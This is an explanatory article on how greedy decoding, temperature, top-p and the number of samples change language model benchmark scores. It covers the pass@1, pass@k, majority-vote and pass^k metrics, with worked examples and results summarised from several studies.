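# Greedy decoding and sampling in language model benchmarks: how temperature and the number of samples change capability and safety scores

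## How a model's answer is chosen and how a benchmark scores it

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. These probabilities don't specify a single answer to a question, so a separate procedure, called decoding, uses them to produce one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and it scores the answers that decoding produces. Evaluators mostly use either greedy decoding, which takes the most probable piece at every step, or sampling, which draws each piece at random according to its probability.

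Choosing between greedy decoding and sampling can change a benchmark score substantially. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. The model solved 58.5% of them with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% over 128 sampled runs. Chance variation between runs cannot account for the gap, because the sampled runs had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, which puts the greedy score more than seven standard deviations above their mean. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, which scored 40.6% greedy and 33.5% sampled on the MATH-500 benchmark. Gaps as wide as Llama's are not typical. GPT-4-Turbo,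 a much stronger model, scored only 5.5 points lower on HumanEval with sampling than with greedy decoding in Song and colleagues' tests. Explaining a 27-point gap for one model starts with how a model chooses a single word.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of the vocabulary on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the model gives every token i a score zᵢ, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

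pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the evaluator sets. At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. A temperature below 1 increases those differences, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 reduces them and spreads the probability out. An equivalent method that is easier to do by hand is to raise each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

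Suppose an answer can begin with only three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the squares are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and A's probability rises to 0.16/0.34, or about 0.47. At T = 2 the power is one half, so we use square roots instead, and A's probability falls to about 0.37.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
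| T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly one.)

The bottom row shows the limit as T falls towards zero. A's logit is only modestly higher than B's and C's, but a small enough temperature turns any lead into near certainty, and in the limit A's probability is 1. This is why people call greedy decoding "temperature zero", although setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software has to treat it as an instruction to choose the token with the largest logit. Temperature changes how often the model chooses a token other than A but not the ranking of the tokens, so A is the most likely at every temperature.

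Aboulalaâ suggests picturing sampling as a dart thrown blindly at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. The token whose piece the dart hits is added to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the line is cut again for the next throw. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces. Greedy decoding uses no dart and always picks the token with the longest piece.

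Sampling uses a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. A sampled run should repeat itself if the seed, settings and software stay the same, but a new seed will usually produce different text. Greedy decoding doesn't use a seed and should give the same text every time. Even then, according to the lecture notes of Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, the output of large-scale services can vary because of small numerical differences in the computation.

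The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows how temperature affects whole answers. It reports asking one model for an unconventional cat name three times at each of three temperatures. At T = 0.2, all three replies were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". At T = 1.4, the replies included "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax".

### Top-k and top-p

At any temperature above zero, however low, every token in the vocabulary keeps some chance of being drawn, and this matters for long answers. Aboulalaâ gives an example where the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of never drawing one is 0.97 to the power 500, which is practically zero. One such token can spoil everything after it, because the model continues from text that contains the mistake. An odd word may do little harm to a story but often breaks a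 computer program, which is probably part of the reason Llama's HumanEval score fell so far when Song and colleagues sampled at T = 1 from the full vocabulary.

Two settings remove unlikely tokens before the model samples one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that k = 1 is greedy decoding and that k equal to the vocabulary size is plain sampling. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because a fixed k works badly at some steps. After "The capital of France is", there may be only one sensible continuation, and k = 50 would keep 49 poor ones. At the start of a story, there may be hundreds of sensible continuations, and k = 50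 would remove most of them. Top-p keeps fewer tokens in the first case and more in the second.

In the three-token example, top-k with k = 2 keeps A and one of the two tied tokens, which raises A's probability from 0.40 to 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. Top-p with p = 0.9 removes nothing, because A and B together hold only 0.70, so C is needed too. With p = 0.4, A alone is enough, and sampling at that step is the same as greedy decoding. A report that gives the temperature but omits top-p therefore doesn't fully specify the distribution the answers were drawn from. The order of these steps also matters, and by convention the software applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p.

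### The likeliest token and the likeliest text

Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step, but this does not always produce the most probable text overall. Hugging Face's tutorial *How to generate text* (2020) gives a two-step example. After the word "The", a model gives "nice" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" a probability of 0.4. After "The nice", the most probable next word is "woman", at 0.4. After "The dog", it is "has", at 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "nice" and then "woman", and the probability of that text is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. "The dog has" has a higher probability, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding cannot produce it because it rejects "dog" at the first step. Sampling at T = 1 would produce "The dog has" in 36% of draws and the greedy text in 20%.

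Finding the most probable text with certainty would require comparing all possible texts. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and an output of ten tokens, for which there are 10⁴⁰ candidate sequences. Greedy decoding needs only 10⁵ token evaluations. Beam search is a compromise that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. Benchmarks of chat models seldom use it, and the most probable text may not be worth finding. Holtzman and colleagues found that decoding for high probability made GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce bland and repetitive prose. The repetition comes from a feedback loop in which each repeat of a phrase makes the model assign a higher probability to repeating it again.

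Loops have not gone away, and on a benchmark they cost marks. Jiang and colleagues decoded mathematics problems greedily with two small models and found that 26 to 32% of the outputs failed to finish within the token budget, most of them because the text had begun to repeat itself. An output that never reaches its final answer normally counts as wrong, whatever the model had worked out before the loop began. (The University of New Mexico page claims that low temperature suppresses loops. The measurements by Holtzman and by Jiang point the other way.)

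### From prompt to score

To run a benchmark, the evaluator places each question in a prompt template and fixes the decoding settings, including the maximum length of a response. The model then produces one or more responses per question. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, labels each response, and the score is an average of the labels.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes one such protocol in unusual detail. The study gave 31 models the same prompts, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the prompt was the problem followed by the word "Solution". A short program scored each response by searching for "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign and taking the number that came next. Read literally, its search pattern would find only the 1 in "1,000",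 and it would accept an equals sign in the middle of the working as well as one at the end. The score therefore partly reflects choices of this kind, and they interact with decoding, because a response that strays from the expected format can be marked wrong even when its arithmetic is right.

There is no common standard for these settings. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code that builds three-dimensional objects, reports its main results at a temperature of 0.7, although the documented default for the Gemini models in its temperature test is 1.0. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, people usually choose a temperature for their application by trial and error. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft set of practices to public comment until March 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,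 says that consistent practices are only starting to emerge.

A capability benchmark counts successes at a task. On HumanEval, a response succeeds if its program passes a set of tests, and on GSM8K, it succeeds if its final number matches the reference answer. Where no reference answer exists, as with open-ended requests in AlpacaEval, a language model compares the response with one from a baseline model, and the score is a win rate. A safety benchmark sends the model requests that it should refuse or handle with care, and the judge labels each response safe or unsafe. The score is either the share of safe responses or the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. Judging these responses is harder than checking GSM8K answers, because a response can open with a refusal and then give the dangerous instructions. Guidance on the two kinds of testing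 has also developed separately. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and automated refusal tests from its document on good evaluation practice.

The two HumanEval scores differ in the last step, averaging. A greedy run produces one text per question and records a one or a zero, while repeated sampling records the share of a question's samples that succeed. HumanEval reports commonly label both averages pass@1. Song and colleagues show how much the two scores can differ on a single GSM8K problem, in which a boy pays $60 for ten karate classes and must work out how many he can miss without the price per class attended rising above $10. Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 4 under greedy decoding, which is correct, so the question added a full mark to its greedy score. Of 128 sampled answers, 89% were wrong, so the question added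 only about 0.11 to the sampled score. The greedy answer was correct by coincidence, because the working subtracted a price of six dollars from a count of ten classes, and a judge that checks only the final number cannot detect this error.

Llama's greedy programs passed the tests far more often than its typical sampled program did, but greedy decoding does not always score higher. The clearest exceptions involve reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. Decoding settings affect every token of that chain, although the judge usually sees only the final answer. In the *3DCodeBench* tests, Gemini 3 Flash Lite at temperature zero used about 63,000 thinking tokens per task, and a chain that long gives a greedy run many chances to fall into a loop. When Jiang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on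 MATH-500, it scored 67.2% with greedy decoding and 83.1% with sampling, the reverse of what they had found for Qwen2.5-Math. They attribute the lower greedy score to repetition that never ends. However, the sampled responses could run to 32,768 tokens and the greedy ones only to 12,288, so some of the 16-point gap may come from the extra room to finish.

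## What pass@1 means under greedy decoding and under sampling

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a pass@1 score on HumanEval of 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. Both scores can be right because they have different estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate. The sampling estimand is the probability that a sampled answer is correct, averaged over all questions. The greedy estimand is the share of questions for which the model's single greedy answer is correct.

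### The success probability of one question

Suppose an evaluator fixes the prompt, the temperature, top-p and the length limit. The per-question success probability, p, is then the chance that one sampled answer to a given question is correct. If p is 0.3, about 300 of every 1,000 sampled answers will be correct. Nobody can observe p directly, but if c of n sampled answers are correct, c/n is an estimate of it. On a benchmark with N questions, the sampled pass@1 estimates the average

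(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If g stands for the mark of 1 or 0 that a question's greedy answer earns, the greedy pass@1 is

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

As the temperature falls to zero, p approaches the mark g, but at the temperatures people normally use, the two can be far apart. In the earlier three-token example, an answer could begin with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at T = 1. The table gives p for two questions, assuming that the first token determines whether the whole answer is right.

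| Setting | Only A leads to a wrong answer | Only A leads to a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |

Greedy decoding can understate or overstate how often the model answers correctly under sampling. When only A is wrong, it scores 0 on a question that the model gets right in 60% of samples at T = 1. When only A is right, it earns full marks even though 60% of samples are wrong. The karate problem from the tests by Song and colleagues, which most samples got wrong, is a real case of this kind.

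On any question where p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the greedy mark differs from p because it has to be 0 or 1. These differences can cancel when averaged over a benchmark. A benchmark with one question of each kind in the table would have an average p of 0.5 at every temperature, and its greedy score would also be 0.5. The two kinds of pass@1 differ over a whole benchmark only when greedy decoding raises the score on some questions by more, in total, than it lowers it on others, or the reverse.

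The left-hand column shows that the greedy answer need not be the model's most common answer. If B and C lead to the same right answer, that answer comes up in 60% of samples at T = 1. Greedy decoding still misses it because it picks the most likely token at each step, and A is more likely than either B or C. The same can happen whenever a model has several good ways to begin a solution and a bad way that is slightly more likely than any one of them.

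### Pass@k and its estimator

Pass@1 is a special case of pass@k, which became standard through Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. They took the metric itself from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

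pass@k = the average over questions of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average for one attempt is 0.36. With ten attempts, the chances of at least one success rise to nearly 1, 0.84 and 0.05, and the average to 0.63. The chance of success has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the average of 0.36 into the formula for ten attempts gives 0.99, because this treats every problem as equally likely to be solved, including the one the model almost never solves.

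Kulal's method is correct on average, but it is noisy, since each problem again contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and his co-workers instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = the average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples that all failed. The fraction is the share of k-sample draws that contain no success. If 3 of 10 samples pass and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 21 of them include only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

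A shortcut is to put c/n directly into the formula for pass@k, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. This would be correct if p were exactly 0.3, but 3 out of 10 is only an estimate. Overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it, so the shortcut is too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing the five samples with replacement, which means the same failed program can be counted as two independent failures.

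A small example shows the bias. If p is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Suppose it is estimated from two samples. Both samples fail a quarter of the time and both succeed a quarter of the time, and the two methods agree in these cases, giving 0 and 1 respectively. The rest of the time one sample succeeds, and the shortcut gives 0.75 while the counting formula gives 1. On average, the shortcut gives 0.625 and the counting formula gives the true value of 0.75. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k. A laboratory that used the shortcut could thus raise a model's score just by drawing more samples.

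With k = 1, both methods reduce to c/n. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a later programming benchmark, notes that most code models have published pass@1 scores, but that these come from very different values of n. The StarCoder evaluation, for example, used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models behind an API. At k = 1, the choice of n affects the score's precision but not the value it estimates.

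The n samples have to be separate attempts at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in which the evaluator takes n to be the number of unit tests run on a single program. With k = 5, a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then scores 0.976, and one that passes 2 of its 5 tests scores 1.000. Both programs are wrong, so each should count as zero successes in one attempt.

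### Why the best temperature rises with k

For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explain that pass@100 needs only one success, so varied attempts are more useful than good but similar ones.

The three-token example reproduces the effect on a benchmark of three questions where A leads to the only right answer on two and to the only wrong answer on the third.

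| Setting | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| T = 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

Greedy decoding is best for one attempt, because the most likely token is right on two questions out of three. Four more attempts don't help, since they all produce the same text. At T = 0.5, a single attempt is worse, but five attempts nearly always include a right answer to every question. Raising the temperature to 1 lowers pass@5 slightly, because the combined drop on the two questions where A is right is larger than the gain on the third.

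Codex-S, a version that OpenAI trained further on correct standalone functions, showed the same pattern with a wider spread. Chen and his co-workers used T = 0 for its pass@1 and T = 1 for its pass@100, so the rise between the two scores reflects both the extra attempts and the higher temperature. These temperatures come from small 2021 models with top-p at 0.95, and there is no reason to expect the same optimum for a current model. The tendency for more samples to favor a higher temperature should be more general, because it follows from the metric.

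Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. The largest Codex model's score with 100 samples is 70.2% in the abstract but 72.3% in the main results table. The largest Codex-S model's headline pass@1 is 37.7%, but a later table lists 32.2%. A figure caption gives T = 0.8 for all samples behind the 37.7%, which conflicts with the stated choice of T = 0. A single greedy run couldn't produce 37.7% either, because solving 61 of HumanEval's 164 problems gives 37.2% and solving 62 gives 37.8%. Most likely, 32.2% is the average at T = 0.8 and 37.7% is an average at some lower temperature, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

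### One name for several procedures

The paper that made pass@1 a standard metric uses both meanings of the term. It defines pass@1 as the average success rate over many samples, but describes calculating it for Codex-S at T = 0, where every sample should be the same.

Developers of reasoning models have mostly settled on the sampled meaning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two reasons for abandoning greedy decoding. Long outputs repeated themselves more often, and scores varied considerably between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. DeepSeek's researchers therefore sampled at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. They drew 64 responses per question on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 8 or 16 on several other benchmarks. They define the score for a question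 as

pass@1 = (1/k) Σ pᵢ

The notation can mislead. Here k is the number of samples drawn, which Chen and his co-workers call n, and pᵢ is the mark for response i, either 0 or 1, not a probability. The formula therefore equals c/n, the fraction of responses that are correct. Drawing 64 responses doesn't give the model 64 chances at the question, as pass@64 would.

Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Light-R1*, used the same definition with 64 samples and measured 72.3% on AIME 2024 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with DeepSeek's published 72.6%. They say that greedy evaluation was workable in the past, and that models with long chains of thought generally do better when sampled.

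*A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) still uses greedy decoding for its main results and reports pass@1 over 32 sampled runs separately. The stated reasons are to make the results reproducible and to avoid overestimating the new method. Sampling raised the scores of both the new model and its baseline, so greedy decoding was the cautious choice there. But a model like Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have scored higher on HumanEval with greedy decoding than with sampling.

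A third procedure is to sample one answer per question and report the share that are correct. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write that most researchers do this with coding agents, models that work on a software task over many steps by reading files and running commands. Each question earns a 0 or a 1, as in a greedy run, but the expected value of a sampled mark is p, so the run estimates the same average as a 64-sample score, with more noise. Repeating a greedy run doesn't bring its score closer to the average of p.

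Published definitions of pass@1 don't always make clear which procedure the evaluator used. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating code-writing models, gives the pass@k formula with n samples and c successes, then writes the k = 1 case as a single output per question, marked 0 or 1. With more than one sample, the formula gives c/n for k = 1, so a reader can't tell from the definition whether the score comes from one program per question or from many.

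### Majority votes

Evaluators can also combine repeated samples by voting. They draw k responses, extract the final answers and grade only the most common one. This method is known as self-consistency, and DeepSeek calls the resulting score cons@k, for consensus. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, from a pass@1 of 77.9% to 86.7%.

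Majority voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen. On a question with two possible answers, if each sample is right with probability p = 0.6, the majority of nine samples is right with probability 0.73. If p is 0.4, that falls to 0.27. With enough samples, the vote is almost always right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second. Pass@k, by contrast, can only rise or stay the same as k grows at fixed settings.

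To benefit from pass@k, a user has to recognise the correct answer among the k samples. This is easy if there are tests to run, but otherwise it may be as hard as solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found that at least one of 100 programs from the largest Codex-S was correct on 77.5% of problems. When they chose one program per problem without seeing the tests, using the highest average log-probability per token, it was correct on 44.5%. Voting doesn't need an answer key, but it needs answers that can be compared, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

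The three-token example shows how voting differs from greedy decoding. Suppose A leads to the right answer and B and C to the same wrong one. At T = 1, a vote over many samples will be wrong and greedy decoding will be right. If B and C instead lead to two different wrong answers, they split the remaining votes, so A's answer is the most common, at 40%, and both methods are right. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, report frequently seeing the opposite failure on classification tasks, where the greedy label was wrong although most sampled labels were right.

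Similar names for different scores can add to the confusion. Joshi and his co-workers call their majority vote "best-of-k". *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "Best-of-4" to mean that at least one of four runs succeeded, which is pass@4. It also reports the average over the four runs, which differs from its Best-of-4 score by 19.4 points on 45 software tasks.

### When every attempt has to succeed

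Someone who relies on an agent every day may care more about whether it ever fails than about whether it can succeed. Pass^k measures the chance that all k attempts at a question succeed, which is pᵏ, averaged over questions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces the metric to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents by Yao and colleagues. Safe@k applies the same idea to safe responses. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code for business software, estimates pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of k-sample draws that contain only successes. With 3 successes in 10 samples, pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.07, and pass@2 is 0.53.

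Bjarnason and colleagues calculated all three scores from ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that agents try to fix. The table gives the results for two open-weight models, each with a different set of tools.

| Model | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

These scores reflect how p varies between tasks. If DeepSWE-preview had the same success probability of 0.344 on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, all three scores would be 34.4%. The measured scores lie between these extremes. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five attempts would produce both successes and failures, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2.

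*AgentLens* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, shows the same mixture in a smaller test. It ran GLM-5.1, chosen as a mid-range model, five times on each of 32 scenarios. The model passed formal checks in all five runs on 15 scenarios, failed all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. These 160 runs give a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 47%.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) uses pass@3 to measure capability, pass@1 to measure the expected performance of a single run, and pass^3 to measure reliability. Its coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. The choice of measure can affect which system looks better. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a simple agent with a single-pass baseline on 17 tasks. The agent had the higher pass@3 with all six models tested, but single-pass configurations were still competitive on pass^3.

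*BC-Bench* does not report pass@k, because repeated retries don't match how its developers expect people to use these agents. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues similarly write that an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs it to work. This is a good argument for pass@1, or for pass^k if the engineer will rely on the agent repeatedly. It fits less well with the measure they propose, "reliability@k", which applies the pass@k formula to whole runs and so, at k = 5, still gives credit for one success in five.

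If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, its pass@k, cons@k and pass^k would all equal its pass@1 for every k. A question that the model always answers correctly under sampling would therefore get the same greedy score as one that it answers correctly in 40% of samples, if the greedy answer to the second question happened to be correct.

### Does one greedy answer misstate capability?

Joshi and colleagues argue that greedy evaluation hides abilities a model already has. To reach that conclusion about a benchmark score, the argument needs four premises:

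1. A model's ability to answer a question is the probability of a correct answer when it samples.
2. Greedy decoding examines only one answer.
3. That answer can be wrong even when correct answers hold most of the probability.
4. Questions like this are common enough to outweigh those on which greedy decoding is right and most samples are wrong.

Defining ability as a probability is reasonable, but that probability depends on the decoding settings. When only A is wrong in the three-token example, p is 0.53 at T = 0.5 and 0.60 at T = 1, and neither is the model's "true" ability. One reason to favour T = 1 without top-p is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but DeepSeek, for example, evaluates its reasoning models at other settings. Joshi and his co-workers accept some of this. Their formula for the probability of success depends on the decoding method, and they attribute these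 abilities to the model and decoder together.

The paper correctly says that greedy decoding examines only one answer, but it also assumes that this answer is the most probable complete text, which greedy decoding doesn't guarantee. This error barely affects the argument, because the evaluator sees only one text either way. The three-token example shows that this text can be wrong when p is above one half and right when p is below one half, so the possibility that greedy decoding hides an ability can't establish that greedy scores are too low overall.

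Only measurement can show how often each case occurs. The paper's evidence comes from BESSTIE, in which models classify reviews and Reddit comments in three varieties of English by sentiment or sarcasm. For most of the open models tested, greedy accuracy was 8 to 22 points below the accuracy of a 16-sample majority vote. But this comparison both replaces greedy decoding with sampling and adds a vote. In the paper's worked example, a question with p = 0.6 and a wrong greedy answer, a nine-sample vote succeeds with probability 0.73. The paper counts all of this as a gain from exploration, but a single sample would already provide 0.60, and voting adds only 0.13.

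The paper also states that a vote can approach certainty when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, but its own formula requires at least half of the samples to be correct, so this holds only when p is at least one half. One of the experiment's two main figures is also labelled a placeholder, so the reported gains deserve limited weight. Comparing greedy decoding with the average single sample would test the argument directly, and the HumanEval results of Song and colleagues suggest the opposite of what the paper argues.

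Another objection, which doesn't depend on any measurement, is that the greedy score is the relevant one for a company whose product runs a model at temperature zero. Its customers receive greedy answers, so a high p at T = 1 would describe answers that none of them will see.

The same reasoning favours the sampled score when the product samples. According to Wen and colleagues, developers commonly deploy models with long chains of thought at a temperature of 0.6, so sampled pass@1 is the better guide to what their users get. The objection is weakest when the test is meant to find out what a model could do in someone else's hands, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack at all. Sampled pass@1 can also be too low for that purpose, because an attacker who can test each program needs only one to work.

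## How much capability scores change with temperature

In their main comparison, Song and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, and three of those models on a seventh, using both greedy decoding and sampling. Each sampled score is an average over 16 to 128 responses per question at T = 1, with top-p switched off. On the six shared benchmarks, the greedy score was higher in 32 of the 42 comparisons, the sampled score was higher in nine, and one was a tie. The widest gap in the main comparison was 27 points, between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's greedy and sampled scores on HumanEval, and most of the other gaps were far smaller.

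The table gives the greedy score minus the sampled score in percentage points, so a negative number means that sampling did better.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Samples per question | Average gap | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Reply to an open-ended request | 16 | −0.4 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| MixEval | Short factual answer | 16 | 0.7 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | Reasoning, then one of several options | 32 | 0.9 | −2.9 to 2.7 |
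| GSM8K | Working, then a number | 128 | 3.8 | 0.7 to 11.5 |
| Arena-Hard | Reply to a technical request | 16 | 3.9 | −0.1 to 7.6 |
| HumanEval | Computer program | 128 | 15.8 | 5.5 to 26.7 |

HumanEval is the only benchmark on which every model scored more than five points lower with sampling than with greedy decoding. Even GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the seven, fell from 89.6% to 84.1%. On GSM8K, six models fell by less than four points, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell from 83.5% to 72.0%. Greedy decoding got the karate problem right by accident in Qwen2-7B-Instruct's GSM8K run, so luck explains at least a little of that model's higher greedy score.

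The seventh benchmark, WildBench, sorts 1,024 requests from real users by type, so scores can be compared across kinds of task within one test. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored almost the same under both methods on creative tasks (42.2 greedy, 42.4 sampled), but sampling lowered its coding and debugging score from 24.1 to 16.0. Yi-1.5-6B-Chat showed the same pattern. Sampling lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's scores on both, by 8.2 points on creative tasks and 10.8 on coding and debugging.

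### Rankings and exceptions

Sampling lowers some models' scores more than others', so the choice of decoding can change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, Song and his co-workers report practically a tie with greedy decoding, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct at 23.7 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 23.5. With sampling, Llama leads by 18.4 to 16.1. Their HumanEval results contain a clearer reversal. Llama beats Yi-1.5-6B-Chat by 10.3 points with greedy decoding but trails it by 3.9 with sampling. Anyone choosing between these two models for a programming tool would need to know how the tool decodes.

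Sampling scored higher than greedy decoding for six of the seven models on AlpacaEval, but the differences are mostly too small to need explaining. Of the nine cases in which sampling scored higher, only two clearly exceed the standard deviation of the sampled runs, both for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2.4 points on AlpacaEval and 2.9 on MMLU-Redux). Mistral-7B-Instruct lost as much from sampling on AlpacaEval as Llama gained. The paper attributes the AlpacaEval result to the type of request, since AlpacaEval's requests are fairly simple and half of them ask for information, whereas more than half of Arena-Hard's involve code. With differences this small, the evidence that sampling suits open-ended requests is weak, though sampling does seem to do little harm on them.

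Song and his colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its sensitivity to sampling. In the Qwen2 family, larger models lost a smaller share of their greedy scores. On GSM8K, sampling lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score by 55%, the 1.5-billion model's by 42% and the 7-billion model's by 14%. On HumanEval, the losses were 61%, 45% and 29%. The three Yi-1.5 models show no such trend on HumanEval, where each lost between 24% and 34%.

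These figures come from the 2024 preprint, which has at least one inconsistency. It gives Qwen2-7B-Instruct's greedy score on MMLU-Redux as 64.4% in one table and 61.0% in another, with a sampled score of 61.7% in both, so whether greedy decoding or sampling scored higher depends on which table is right. Song and colleagues published the paper at the NAACL conference in 2025, and its abstract again concludes that greedy decoding generally does better. All seven models predate the reasoning models now in wide use, and five have fewer than ten billion parameters.

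### Tests that found little change

Renze and Guven (2024) tested temperatures from 0 to 1 on multiple-choice problems and found no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Song et al. cite this result and report that their own temperature test on MMLU agrees with it. They also found only small gaps between greedy decoding and sampling on multiple-choice questions, so the two papers are consistent here, although they are sometimes presented as conflicting.

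*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) extends the comparison to models from 2025 and 2026. La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and greedy scores are published for ten of them. He kept the prompts, length limits and scoring program the same and switched off the long chain of thought in models that have one. On GSM8K, the median gap between greedy decoding and T = 1 was 1.8 points over the ten models, compared with 3.2 points over Song's seven. The largest gap was 8.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B, while Qwen3.5-9B scored two points higher with sampling. La Rosa used only 50 questions from each benchmark, so a single question is worth two points, which is more than the median gap.

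His second benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question and needs about twice as much text to answer. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.0 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 38.0 |
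| Hermes-3-8B | 52.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 |

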